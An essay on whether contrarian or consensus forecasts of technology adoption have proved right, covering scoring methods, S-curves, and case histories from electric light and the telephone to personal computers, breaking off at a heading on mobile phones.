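# Contrarian and Consensus Forecasts of Technology Adoption: Which Have Been Right

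## What counts as a contrarian forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Technology forecasting means estimating whether a new technology will work, when it will arrive and how many people will use it. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the field took shape after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which inventions would matter militarily. The RAND Corporation, which began advising the Air Force in the late 1940s, developed ways of questioning panels of experts. Private companies took up forecasting in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s.

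At any given date most informed people expect roughly the same things of a technology, and a few people expect something very different. Some of those dissenters are famous because events bore them out. Whether dissenters as a whole have forecast better than the majority is a harder question, and memory is a poor guide to it, because someone who bet against general opinion and lost seldom leaves a story behind. (Statisticians call this a selection effect: an error that comes from choosing cases by how they turned out.)

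For the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser studied forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He found that people can easily list old predictions that look prescient to argue that long-range forecasting works, or ones that look silly to argue that it doesn't. He looked for large collections of scored forecasts instead, but was disappointed by what he found. Many old forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because nobody defined "reliable".

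### Consensus and dissent

A consensus forecast is the view that most informed people held at a given date. Surveys, official projections, market research, prices or the median answer of a panel can show what that view was, but a single quotation from an eminent person can't. The clearest evidence comes from RAND's Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the answers settle. The median of the final answers is a dated consensus forecast. Some researchers think the push towards agreement suppresses useful dissent, so the median may overstate how much the experts agreed.

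A contrarian (or dissenting) forecast is a dated forecast that differs clearly from the consensus forecast of the same date. The date matters because the consensus changes over time. Someone who predicted in 1995 that every home would have a computer was repeating what many people already thought.

Research on stock analysts uses a similar definition. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, sorted forecasts of company earnings into "bold" and "herding". As Yin and Zhang explain in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, a forecast is bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Including the previous forecast rules out forecasts that differ from the consensus but have moved towards it. Few people regularly publish forecasts about the same technology, so technology forecasts can usually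 be compared only with the consensus.

The analysts' definition also groups forecasts far above the consensus with those far below it. For technology, averaging the two would give a score that describes neither. Optimistic dissenters expect a technology to spread more widely or sooner than the consensus does, while sceptical dissenters expect it to spread less widely or later. Most attempts at innovation fail, as the economist Nathan Rosenberg points out in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, so someone who predicts that every new device will fail will usually be right without knowing anything about devices. Someone who predicts that every device will succeed will usually be wrong, but will have predicted every success.

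The consensus can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. According to the short essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, technology forecasts are on the whole far too optimistic, but railways, cars, computers and mobile phones all spread further than people expected. By Rosenberg's account, the prevailing view before 1950 was that a few computers would probably satisfy the whole world's demand, so the contrarian forecast at that time was the optimistic one.

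Forecasters can also dissent for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Yin and Zhang found that, from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were trailing their colleagues partway through the year were more likely to make bold forecasts in the rest of it. A trailing analyst gains nothing by copying the leaders. These analysts' extra boldness was also less informative than that of analysts who were ahead. However, Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones on average, so the gambles don't outweigh the informed forecasts. But both studies concern earnings that a company will report within months, and predicting those is very different from making a twenty-year forecast about an invention.

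### Whether, when and what for

A forecaster can be wrong about whether a technology will spread, about when, or about what people will use it for. Treating these separate errors as one keeps arguments about old forecasts from being settled.

Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers in 1949. Rosenberg judges him less harshly than most people do. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long, and the market for machines like that was tiny. Sceptics like Watson can be right about the existing product but wrong about the technology, in his case because he did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

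Predicting when an event will happen seems to be a different skill from predicting whether it will. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that quantitative methods gave more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. But methods that relied on experts produced the most forecasts of events that eventually occurred. This suggests that experts are fairly good at predicting what will happen but poor at predicting the year.

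Even inventors get the uses of their technology wrong. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between points that no wire could join, such as a ship and the shore, and thought his customers would be steamship companies, newspapers and navies. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first would not apply for a patent on the laser because light waves had never mattered to telephones, but lasers and optical fibre later transformed the telephone network. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, *The New York Times* ran a small item in its radio column, suggesting the device might improve hearing aids.

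Adoption means the share of possible users who use a technology, not its invention or first demonstration. A forecaster who is wrong about what a technology will be used for will therefore also be wrong about how many people will use it. If the possible users of radio are shipping lines and navies, full adoption is a few thousand sets. Marconi could have been exactly right about that market and still have missed nearly all of radio's eventual users.

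### The S-curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the supply of new users runs out. Plotted against time it makes a stretched letter S. The S-curve is the most common growth curve in the studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviews, and the simplest version is the logistic curve:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $t$ is the year, $t_0$ is the year when half of the possible users have the technology, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning users divided by non-users. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor, $e^k$, every year.

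Suppose a technology takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of possible users. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, so $k = \ln(81)/20$, or about 0.22, and the odds triple every five years. Going from 1% (odds of 1:99) to 50% (even odds) is a factor of 99, which takes $\ln(99)/0.22$, or about 21 years. The rise from 1% to 10% takes about 11 of those years.

A sceptic might forecast, when the technology is at 1%, that it will never pass 10% of the market. This forecast would appear correct for nearly eleven years. A more careful sceptic might forecast that fewer than 25% of people will have the technology in fifteen years. This would be correct, since the share by then is 21%, though it reaches 45% five years later.

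Wagenvoort (2026) fitted curves to 120 past cases of technological growth in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, and found them consistently lopsided. Under the curve that fitted best, growth is fastest at about 46% of the final level, compared with 50% for the logistic, so the logistic is close enough for rough work.

Estimating the final level of adoption is a bigger problem. The formula above assumes that every possible user eventually adopts, but a forecaster usually has to estimate a ceiling as well. Early on this is close to impossible, because a low ceiling with fast growth and a high ceiling with slow growth produce nearly the same first few points. Wagenvoort simulated thousands of adoption histories with a known ceiling, fitted S-curves to the early part of each, and found that the fits put the ceiling too low and the midpoint too early. The error could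 persist even when the fit used 30% of the curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of the field, also reports that fitted S-curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and advises favouring the estimate with the highest ceiling. Wagenvoort sees this bias as a statistical explanation of Amara's law, the adage that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

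### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the usual measure of probability forecasts. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For yes-or-no events, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier's version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Every Brier score below uses the form in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), which counts each event once and runs from 0 to 1.

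Suppose the consensus gives a 20% chance that half of households will own some device by a certain year, and a dissenter gives 70%. If it happens, the consensus scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the dissenter (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the consensus scores 0.04 and the dissenter 0.49. Over twenty such events, the two tie if nine happen, and the dissenter does better only if ten or more do. A single famous success is weak evidence about which probability was better.

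Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't game, and he succeeded. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound confident raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse. A score is called "proper" if forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they believe.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Brier checked it on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Muehlhauser's example is a person who always gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

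*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the long-run average as the baseline a forecast should beat. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.21, and the actual forecasts did better, at about 0.10. This comparison is hard to make for technology because it is rarely obvious which past inventions to include in the average.

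### Scoring a date, and something to beat

Most historical technology forecasts don't include a probability. They give a year, or a share of users by a year. The natural measure for these is the timing error, which is the year the prediction came true minus the year forecast. The error is positive if the forecast was too early and negative if it was too late. If the prediction hasn't come true yet, the error so far is a minimum.

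In the earlier example of a technology at 1%, an optimist says it will reach half of its possible users in 10 years, and a sceptic says 40. After ten years the share is 8%, far short of the optimist's forecast. It reaches half in year 21, so the optimist's timing error is plus 11 years and the sceptic's is minus 19. The optimist was closer, but scoring the forecasts at year ten would have favoured the sceptic.

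Scorers must choose how strictly to treat near misses, and their results depend on that choice. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies define accuracy the same way.

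Any score also needs a standard of comparison, because some forecasts are easy. The minimum standard is a forecast of no change. *Experts' earning forecasts* applies it to stock analysts by using last year's earnings as the forecast for the coming year. The same standard applies to both consensus and contrarian forecasts. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examined a panel of forecasts from versions of Google's Gemini model and found that the panel's average error on asset returns was close to that of a no-change forecast, so agreement within the panel was no sign of skill.

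The more demanding standard is trend extrapolation, which continues a measured trend at its past rate. The National Research Council's caution is that it works only while the forces behind the trend stay much the same. For the technology in the example, which begins by roughly tripling its share every five years, the two standards give:

| Years after reaching 1% | Actual share | No-change forecast | Trend extrapolation |
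|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| 15 | 21% | 1% | 27% |
| 20 | 45% | 1% | 81% |
| 25 | 71% | 1% | 243% |

The extrapolated trend is almost perfect for ten years but absurd by year 25. Fitting an S-curve to the early figures avoids this problem but, on Wagenvoort's evidence, tends to give forecasts that are too low. The no-change forecast is poor throughout, but at year ten it is only 7 points off, compared with 42 for the optimist who expected 50%. A sceptical dissenter who beats the optimists may therefore have done no better than the no-change forecast.

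### Five facts for each case

To judge a dissenting forecast from the past, one needs to know:

1. The date of the forecast.
2. The consensus at that date, and the evidence for it.
3. The dissenting forecast, and whether it was optimistic or sceptical.
4. The outcome, including when it came and what people used the technology for.
5. How long it took before a fair observer could have said who was right.

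Popular stories usually lack at least one of the things needed to score a forecast. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called gas turbines impractical for aircraft because a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year, Rosenberg reports, the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The story has a date, fair evidence of expert opinion and a quick outcome for the engine itself. But Rosenberg's account doesn't include a dated forecast by anyone who disagreed with the committee, so the story is evidence that a panel of experts made a bad mistake but doesn't yet count as a win for a contrarian.

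## Case histories: electricity and the telephone

Dated forecasts from people who disagreed with the experts exist for electric light and the telephone, but not for the gas turbine. Inventors stated their expectations in public or in letters, and electricians, rivals and officials argued that they were wrong. Some famous quotations about both inventions are hard to trace to an original document.

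### Electric light

One kind of electric light, the arc lamp, already worked by 1878. It drives a current across the gap between two carbon rods and gives an intense light, good for streets and harbours. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, lists trials that year at Billingsgate Market and on the Victoria Embankment in London. In February 1879 the Lyttelton Times, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that in a markets committee's trial the light "had admirably succeeded" for the riverside and the street, but was not yet strong enough to replace the ordinary lamps inside the market.

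In September 1878 nobody had a practical electric lamp small enough to replace a gas jet in a sitting room. Electricians called this the problem of "subdividing" the light. That month Thomas Edison, already famous for the phonograph, told the *New York Sun* that he had solved it. He said the public would see the result in "a few weeks", people would give up gas, and the same wire would run elevators and sewing machines. Gas shares fell in London that October, so some investors believed him.

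Most electricians didn't. William Preece, the electrician of the British Post Office, told a London audience in February 1879 that subdividing the light was "an absolute ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. He had a calculation behind him. Suppose a generator supplies a voltage $E$, the generator and its wires have resistance $\rho$, and $n$ lamps of resistance $r$ hang side by side on the circuit. Each lamp then receives the power

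$$P = \frac{E^2 r}{(r + n\rho)^2}$$

If $r$ is small compared with $n\rho$, the power in each lamp is inversely proportional to the square of the number of lamps. Light falls faster than heat, and Preece said the light fell with the cube of the number.

Edison's solution follows from the same formula. If $r$ is much larger than $n\rho$, each lamp gets about $E^2/r$ however many there are. With 0.1 ohm in the generator and wires, going from one lamp to a hundred cuts the power in each 1-ohm lamp by 99%, but in each 100-ohm lamp by only 17%. So Edison looked for a thin filament with a high resistance. Preece's algebra was correct, but he assumed low-resistance lamps, much as Watson assumed that computers would stay as big as ENIAC.

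Writers usually cite the British parliamentary inquiry of 1879 to show that experts were foolish about electric light. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* repeats the popular version, in which the committee found Edison's work "unworthy of the attention of practical or scientific men", and gives no source. According to the UK Parliament's *Lighting by Electricity*, the committee's job was to consider whether town councils and gas companies should be allowed to supply electric light, not to judge Edison. The House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity*, published in June 1879, runs to 249 pages with its minutes of evidence, so a quotation from it should be traceable to a page. The chairman, Lyon Playfair, was curious about Edison's work. In his *Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison* of 27 October 1879, he asked whether he could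 visit Edison's laboratory and whether the light was ready to show. Preece's lecture is much better evidence of what electricians thought.

Opinion soon turned against the electric light. Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about old science, found two 1879 articles by W. H. Stone in London's *Popular Science Review*. January's had the neutral title "The Electric Light", but by June Stone was writing about the light's "collapse". Ptak thinks both titles were correct in a limited way, because Edison still had no good lamp. Gas shares had also recovered by June.

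A carbon filament burned through the night in Edison's laboratory in October 1879, about a year after the "few weeks" he had predicted were up. His first permanent power station, on Pearl Street in New York, opened in September 1882 with about 400 lamps. According to the federal government's historical statistics, 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907, 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1930. Edison correctly predicted that electric light would succeed, but he badly underestimated how long it would take. Gas companies kept growing for decades, first with a brighter gas mantle and then by selling gas for cooking and heating, so investors who kept their gas shares did not need to be right about light bulbs.

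### Which current, and whose power station

Pearl Street supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which could reach customers only within about a mile because too much power was lost in the wires. A wire of resistance $R$ carrying power $P$ at voltage $V$ loses $P^2R/V^2$ as heat, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth. Transformers could raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again at the customer's door, which was not possible with direct current at the time.

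George Westinghouse began selling alternating-current systems in 1886. Direct current was the established system, so Westinghouse was the optimistic dissenter. Edison wrote that November that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months and that the system would never be free from danger. By the end of 1887 Westinghouse had 68 stations to Edison's 121. By 1889 the market was moving against Edison, which made him the sceptical dissenter, and he wrote that year that he would like to prohibit alternating current altogether. In 1893 the physicist Lord Kelvin still urged the builders of the Niagara Falls power plant not to use alternating current. They used it anyway, and from 1896 the plant sent power to Buffalo, more than twenty miles away.

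Edison was partly right about city centres, where customers lived close together and direct current served them well enough. New York's utility did not switch off its last direct-current supply until 2007. But in 1889 he wrongly forecast, against expert opinion, that alternating current could not be made safe enough for general use. He had far more experience in the industry by then than in 1878, when he had been right against the experts.

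Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, disagreed with the consensus about how factories should get their electricity. In 1892 he left a senior post at General Electric to run the much smaller Chicago Edison company. He believed that a few very large stations, serving customers who needed power at different hours, could sell electricity more cheaply than a factory could make its own. Most factories with electric motors generated their own current at the time, and they continued to for longer than Insull's reputation might suggest.

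### Electric power in factories

Edison said in 1878 that his wire would carry power as well as light. Factories did eventually switch to electric motors, and the change can be dated from the US census. The table uses Atack and Bateman's figures from *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. The last column shows how much of the motors' power came from purchased electricity.

| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Share of motor power using bought current |
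|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Devine (1983) puts the 1929 figure a little lower, at about 78%, and dates the first use of a motor in a factory to 45 years earlier. Motors' share of factory power passed half around 1918, some forty years after Edison's interview. Insull was proved right at about the same time, as purchased electricity overtook the electricity that factories generated themselves between 1914 and 1919.

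A forecaster in 1904 who extended the trend of the previous five years would have expected motors to have 30% in 1909, which was close, and 78% in 1914, which was double the actual figure. A forecast of no change would have been 13 points off in 1909 and 27 in 1914, so extrapolation was much more accurate for the first date but less accurate for the second.

In 1990, when people were asking why computers had not yet raised productivity, the economist Paul David gave the standard explanation for why factory electrification took so long. In an old factory, one steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran down from the shaft to every machine. The first electric motors replaced the engine and turned the same shaft. This saved some fuel, but the whole shaft still had to turn even when only one machine was in use, and the building still had to be tall and strong enough to support the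 shaft and belts. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, because owners could then put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But an owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap them, so the change had to wait for new factories, cheaper power, and engineers who knew how to design for it.

The productivity statistics fit this account. David and Wright, in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, found that productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to capital and labour, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Their figures don't attribute all of that growth to electricity, and a jump of that size probably had several causes. Still, a sceptic who said in 1910 that electricity had done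 little for factory productivity was correct, but a forecast that this would never change would have looked wrong after about ten years.

### The telephone: what the experts thought

The best evidence of the consensus comes from telegraph experts, who knew the most about sending signals over wires. In 1874 Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment, showed audiences of these experts that he could send musical tones over a wire. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) describes the reaction. The industry's leading journal, *The Telegrapher*, pointed out that a German schoolmaster, Johann Reis, had built a "telephone" in 1861 and that it had no practical use. One of Gray's own patent lawyers called the Reis device "merely a toy". But at least one person disagreed, an unnamed Western Union official quoted in the *New York Times*, who thought that operators would in time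 talk to each other instead of telegraphing. Western Union was the dominant telegraph company, and it later became famous for failing to see the telephone's potential.

Gray agreed with the majority. In October 1875 he wrote to his lawyer that Alexander Graham Bell was spending all his energies on the talking telegraph, which had "no commercial value at present", because existing methods could do more business over a line. The letter is real, and its reasoning was sensible for 1875, when everyone wanted a telegraph that could send many messages over one wire at once. His view in June 1876 is harder to defend, because he watched Bell's telephone work at the Philadelphia exhibition and still told an associate that its commercial value would be limited. He had filed notice of his own version at the Patent Office on 14 February that year, a few hours after Bell applied for a patent, and had then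 let the matter drop.

Bell was a teacher of the deaf and an amateur inventor. Two weeks after filing his patent application, before he had heard a word through the instrument, he wrote to his father that he was "sure of fame, fortune and success". He made a much better forecast in a March 1878 letter to the backers of a British telephone company. He described cables running under the streets like gas and water pipes, with branches into houses, shops and factories, and a central office that could connect any two of them. He expected people in different cities to talk this way eventually.

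Preece was also sceptical of the telephone. In evidence to the lighting committee in 1879, he said that accounts of its use in America were probably a little exaggerated, and that Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. The popular version, that Americans need the telephone and the British don't, is blunter than his words but fair to what he meant.

In 1878 Theodore Vail left his job running the US railway mail service to manage the Bell company. A colleague later recalled, in American Heritage, that Vail had put about $4,000 of savings into telephone stock and that his friends expected the bubble to burst. An assistant postmaster general wrote to him mockingly that there would soon be more telephone companies than sewing machine companies, and called the telephone "a damned old Yankee notion". After Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, Americans did start thousands of telephone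 companies.

According to Casson's *The History of the Telephone*, a popular account published in 1910, 778 telephones were in use in August 1877. By the time he wrote, the United States had seven million, about one for every thirteen people. Vail, by then president of AT&T, the Bell system's parent company, had made "universal service" its slogan. The share of American households with a telephone did not reach half until 1946, 68 years after Bell's letter.

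### The "electrical toy"

One of the best-known bad forecasts in business history is that of William Orton, the president of Western Union, who is supposed to have turned down an offer to buy Bell's patents for $100,000, asking, "What use could this company make of an electrical toy?"

The exact words appear in Casson's book, published 32 years after Orton's death, and Casson cites no document. He also uses the word elsewhere in the book, where Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's future father-in-law and backer, dismisses the telephone as a "scientific toy" and a Boston banker orders "that playtoy" off his wall. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, traces Orton's view of the telephone as a toy to an 1884 book by George Prescott, who had worked under Orton as an electrician. That source is earlier, but it still appeared six years after Orton died. Chauncey Depew, a railroad lawyer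 who decided against investing in Bell, also remembered Orton calling it a toy, but he was writing in the 1920s. Telegraph people had been calling speaking devices toys since at least 1874, so Orton may well have said something like it.

A longer document, a committee report dated November 1876 that calls the telephone "idiotic on the face of it", is a fake. Michael Wolff noticed in IEEE Spectrum (1976) that it is addressed to Depew as president of Western Union, a post he never held. Wondermark's *True Stuff* traces it to a 1968 engineering journal, whose contributor had combined two versions circulating among Boston engineers.

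Even the offer is poorly documented. Wolff thought the only evidence for it was a 1913 recollection by Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, though Casson had printed the same sum in 1910. Hochfelder found letters by Hubbard suggesting the two sides negotiated on and off from October 1876 to December 1877, but Western Union's letterbooks contain no mention of talks before February 1878.

Even if Orton did refuse, he may not have been forecasting that few people would use telephones. In Depew's telling, Orton also said that if the thing had any value, Western Union owned Gray's patents and would take the business away from Bell. Western Union then tried to do so. It set up a telephone company, with Edison and Gray among its inventors, and fought Bell until an 1879 agreement left telephones to Bell and telegraphs to Western Union. Orton's mistake seems to have been more about patents than about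 customers. Hubbard himself doubted in January 1878 whether anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's 1876 patent, and thought the useful features were in the 1877 patent.

### Who foresaw what

In 1983 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool published a study of which old predictions about the telephone had come true. The people building the system did best, and Pool thought this was because they asked both whether something was technically possible and who would pay for it. Journalists and reformers did worse. For example, they predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, which neither the telephone's developers nor experts on policing had forecast.

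I'd treat this finding with some care.

The system's builders could also make their forecasts come true, because they set the prices and decided where the wires went. Some forecasters who combined the two skills still failed.

The clearest case is broadcasting. Many people in the 1870s and 1880s expected the telephone to bring concerts, plays and sermons into the home. Bell demonstrated the telephone in 1876 by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy. In 1893 Theodore Puskas, who had worked with Edison, opened a telephone newspaper in Hungary. According to American Heritage, subscribers could listen to news, stock prices and reports from parliament during the day, and to theatre and concerts in the evening. The service eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. Puskas understood the technology and found paying customers, but radio did the same job without a wire to each house. He was right that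 people wanted entertainment delivered to their homes but wrong about how it would be delivered.

In 1880 Bell sent speech along a beam of light with a device he called the photophone, which he later ranked above the telephone. The *New York Times* mocked it, asking whether he planned to hang sunbeams on telegraph poles. Clouds and rain blocked the beam, and the photophone never became a business in his lifetime, although optical fibres now carry telephone calls as light. Nikola Tesla, whose motor had helped alternating current win over direct current, began building a tower on Long Island in 1901 to send messages, and eventually power, across the Atlantic without wires. His backer, J. P. Morgan, refused to put in more money, and the tower came down in 1917.

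### The cases side by side

The table lists the five facts for each forecast. Westinghouse, Insull and Puskas mostly showed what they expected by where they put their money or careers, so their forecasts are harder to score than Edison's or Bell's.

| Forecast and date | Consensus then, and the evidence | Direction | Outcome | Time until clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison: small electric lamps in weeks, 1878 | Impossible, in Preece's lecture; investors were divided | Optimistic | Right about whether; the lamp took a year, the power station four | 4 years |
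| Bell: wires to homes and a central office, 1878 | Little commercial value, in Gray's letters and the telegraph press | Optimistic | Right | 2 years for a business, 68 for half of US homes |
| Bell: the photophone, 1880 | A joke, in the press; thin evidence | Optimistic | Failed in his lifetime | Decades |
| Westinghouse: alternating current, 1886 | Direct current, by number of stations | Optimistic | Right, though direct current lasted in city centres | 10 years |
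| Edison: alternating current too dangerous, 1889 | Moving to alternating current, by new stations | Sceptical | Wrong | 7 years |
| Insull: factories will buy power, 1892 | Factories make their own, by horsepower | Optimistic | Right | About 25 years |
| Puskas: broadcasting by telephone, 1893 | Telephones are for conversation, by how people used them | Optimistic | Wrong about the technology | About 30 years |
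| Tesla: wireless power, 1901 | Power needs wires, by investment | Optimistic | Wrong | 16 years at most |

Of the seven optimistic dissents, four were right about whether the technology would be adopted and three were wrong. The one sceptical dissent was wrong. These counts don't give a success rate, because the forecasts are on the list partly for being famous. Even the failed ones came mostly from men who had succeeded at something else, and the list leaves out unknown inventors with bad ideas.

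Sceptical dissenters are also scarce here because the experts were already sceptical. A sceptic could be a contrarian only after the majority had come to believe in the technology. This happened in Britain in 1882, when investors rushed to buy shares in new electric light companies, most of which were gone within a few years. The people who stayed out of that boom were right, but hardly anyone recorded their names.

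## Case histories: personal computers, mobile phones and the internet

People who doubted computers and the internet are easier to find because they published their doubts in magazines with known publication dates. Trade papers and regulators also counted the machines and subscribers, so many of these forecasts can be scored. The two best-known forecasts are exceptions because neither has a good source.

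### "Five computers"

People credit Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM with saying in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." Nobody has found the remark in anything from his lifetime. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) traces the quotation back to a 1986 message on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, thirty years after Watson died. Bott's *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005) reports that Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, doubted the quotation, and the IEEE Computer Society's biography calls it "probably apocryphal".

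The number five probably comes from Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told IBM's stockholders about the 701 on 28 April 1953. IBM had offered this large computer to about 20 possible customers when it was still a plan on paper. It expected five orders and, in the wording Brennek gives, "came home with orders for 18". IBM underestimated demand by a factor of more than three, but only for one sales trip. A contributor to ClassicCmp (2010), a mailing list about old computers, thinks five orders was an optimistic target for a machine that didn't exist yet. Rosenberg's account of the elder Watson's doubts in 1949 doesn't depend on the number.

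Schnaars and Carvalho studied expectations about computers from the 1940s to 1964, according to a summary by the IT History Society. They found that expectations were pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic in the 1950s and realistic from 1958. Optimism about computers was therefore a contrarian view in 1945 but a common one by 1955.

### What Ken Olsen said

Ken Olsen ran Digital Equipment Corporation, which made minicomputers, machines that a whole department shared. He supposedly told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer" at home. Fred Shapiro, who edits a dictionary of quotations, looked for a record from around that year and found none, not even in *Time*, which is usually cited as the source. His query appears in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (Goranson, 2016), a thread on a linguists' mailing list.

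In the same thread, O'Toole (2016) traced the line attributed to Olsen to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of bad predictions that cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl in a footnote. Ahl had worked at DEC and wanted the company to sell a personal computer, but the plan failed because Olsen did not support it. In an account from October 1984, Olsen makes much the same remark at the meeting where Ahl presented the plan. The quotation therefore depends on the memory of one man, who had lost an argument with Olsen.

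Snopes, the fact-checking site, classes the quotation as a legend because Olsen meant something else by "computer". By his account, he was rejecting a central machine that would run the whole house, down to planning the meals. He had computers at home, and his wife played Scrabble on them. His explanation is plausible, but he gave it more than twenty years later, so it too relies on memory. If he meant that kind of machine, his forecast was right for decades.

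In 1982 the magazine *Infosystems* quoted Olsen as saying that home computers were "in closets unused". In 1983 *Business Week* quoted him as saying that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because office workers wanted to share files, which would make the minicomputer more important than ever. Both quotations come from search snippets, and O'Toole warns that he hadn't checked the second on paper.

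The 1983 forecast was a clear sceptical dissent, and it was wrong. Olsen was right that offices wanted to share files, but they did it by wiring personal computers together, using a standard DEC had helped to set. Compaq, which had grown by making copies of IBM's PC, bought DEC in 1998.

### IBM's forecast for its own PC

IBM launched its Personal Computer on 12 August 1981. According to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), the team that designed it expected to sell a million in three years. IBM's corporate planners did not believe this and cut the target to 200,000, which left the company short of machines that autumn. Three years later, IBM had sold about a million.

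Other accounts give different figures. Bradley (1990), one of the PC's designers, remembered a company estimate of about 250,000 over five years, and wrote that in some months IBM later built and sold nearly that many. Farquhar, in *How Many IBM PCs Sold*, writes that IBM expected to sell 1,000 in the first six months and made 60,000. The 1,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the other two, but in all three accounts IBM's estimate was far too low. By 1987 the company had sold 3.3 million of the original model and 7.4 million of the whole line.

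The team was certainly contrarian inside IBM, but it disagreed less with market researchers outside the company. Companies were selling small computers in the hundreds of thousands by 1980, and analysts expected sales to grow 40% a year. If 1980 sales were 500,000, that growth would mean about 4.3 million sales from 1982 to 1984. The team's forecast of one million was less than a quarter of that, and the planners' forecast of 200,000 was less than a twentieth, although IBM then had 40% of the world computer market.

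The researchers' forecast was also too low. Farquhar counts about 60 million IBM PCs and compatibles sold from 1981 to 1989 and estimates that they had 55% of the market, which implies sales of roughly 110 million small computers of all makes. Even starting from sales of a million in 1980, growth of 40% a year gives a total of only 69 million over the same period.

Some of the most informed sceptics were IBM's rivals. Gary Kildall, who wrote the leading operating system for small business computers, thought IBM's culture gave it little chance in this market (Trifunovic, *When the IBM PC Came to Town*). He was right about the culture, but he didn't know that IBM was already working around it. In July 1980 Bill Lowe, an IBM executive, had made the same criticism of IBM's culture to top management, and the chief executive responded by putting the personal computer project in a separate unit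 that reported directly to him.

### The home-computer slump

Home computers had their own boom in the early 1980s, followed by a bust. Texas Instruments left the business in late 1983, and Coleco gave up its Adam computer in early 1985. IBM stopped making its home model, the PCjr, that March, after selling 530,000 in all. IBM had been far too cautious in 1981, but within a few years it was too optimistic. It also overestimated demand for the XT, a PC with a hard drive, and when it cancelled orders for drives, one supplier, Miniscribe, got into financial trouble.

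The US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984, 15% in 1989, 23% in 1993 and 51% in 2000. Olsen's remark about closets looked right during the slump and for some years afterward. A 1984 forecast that the share would never pass 25% would still have looked right in 1993. An enthusiast who predicted computers in half of all homes by 1990 would have been ten years early.

### 900,000 mobile phones

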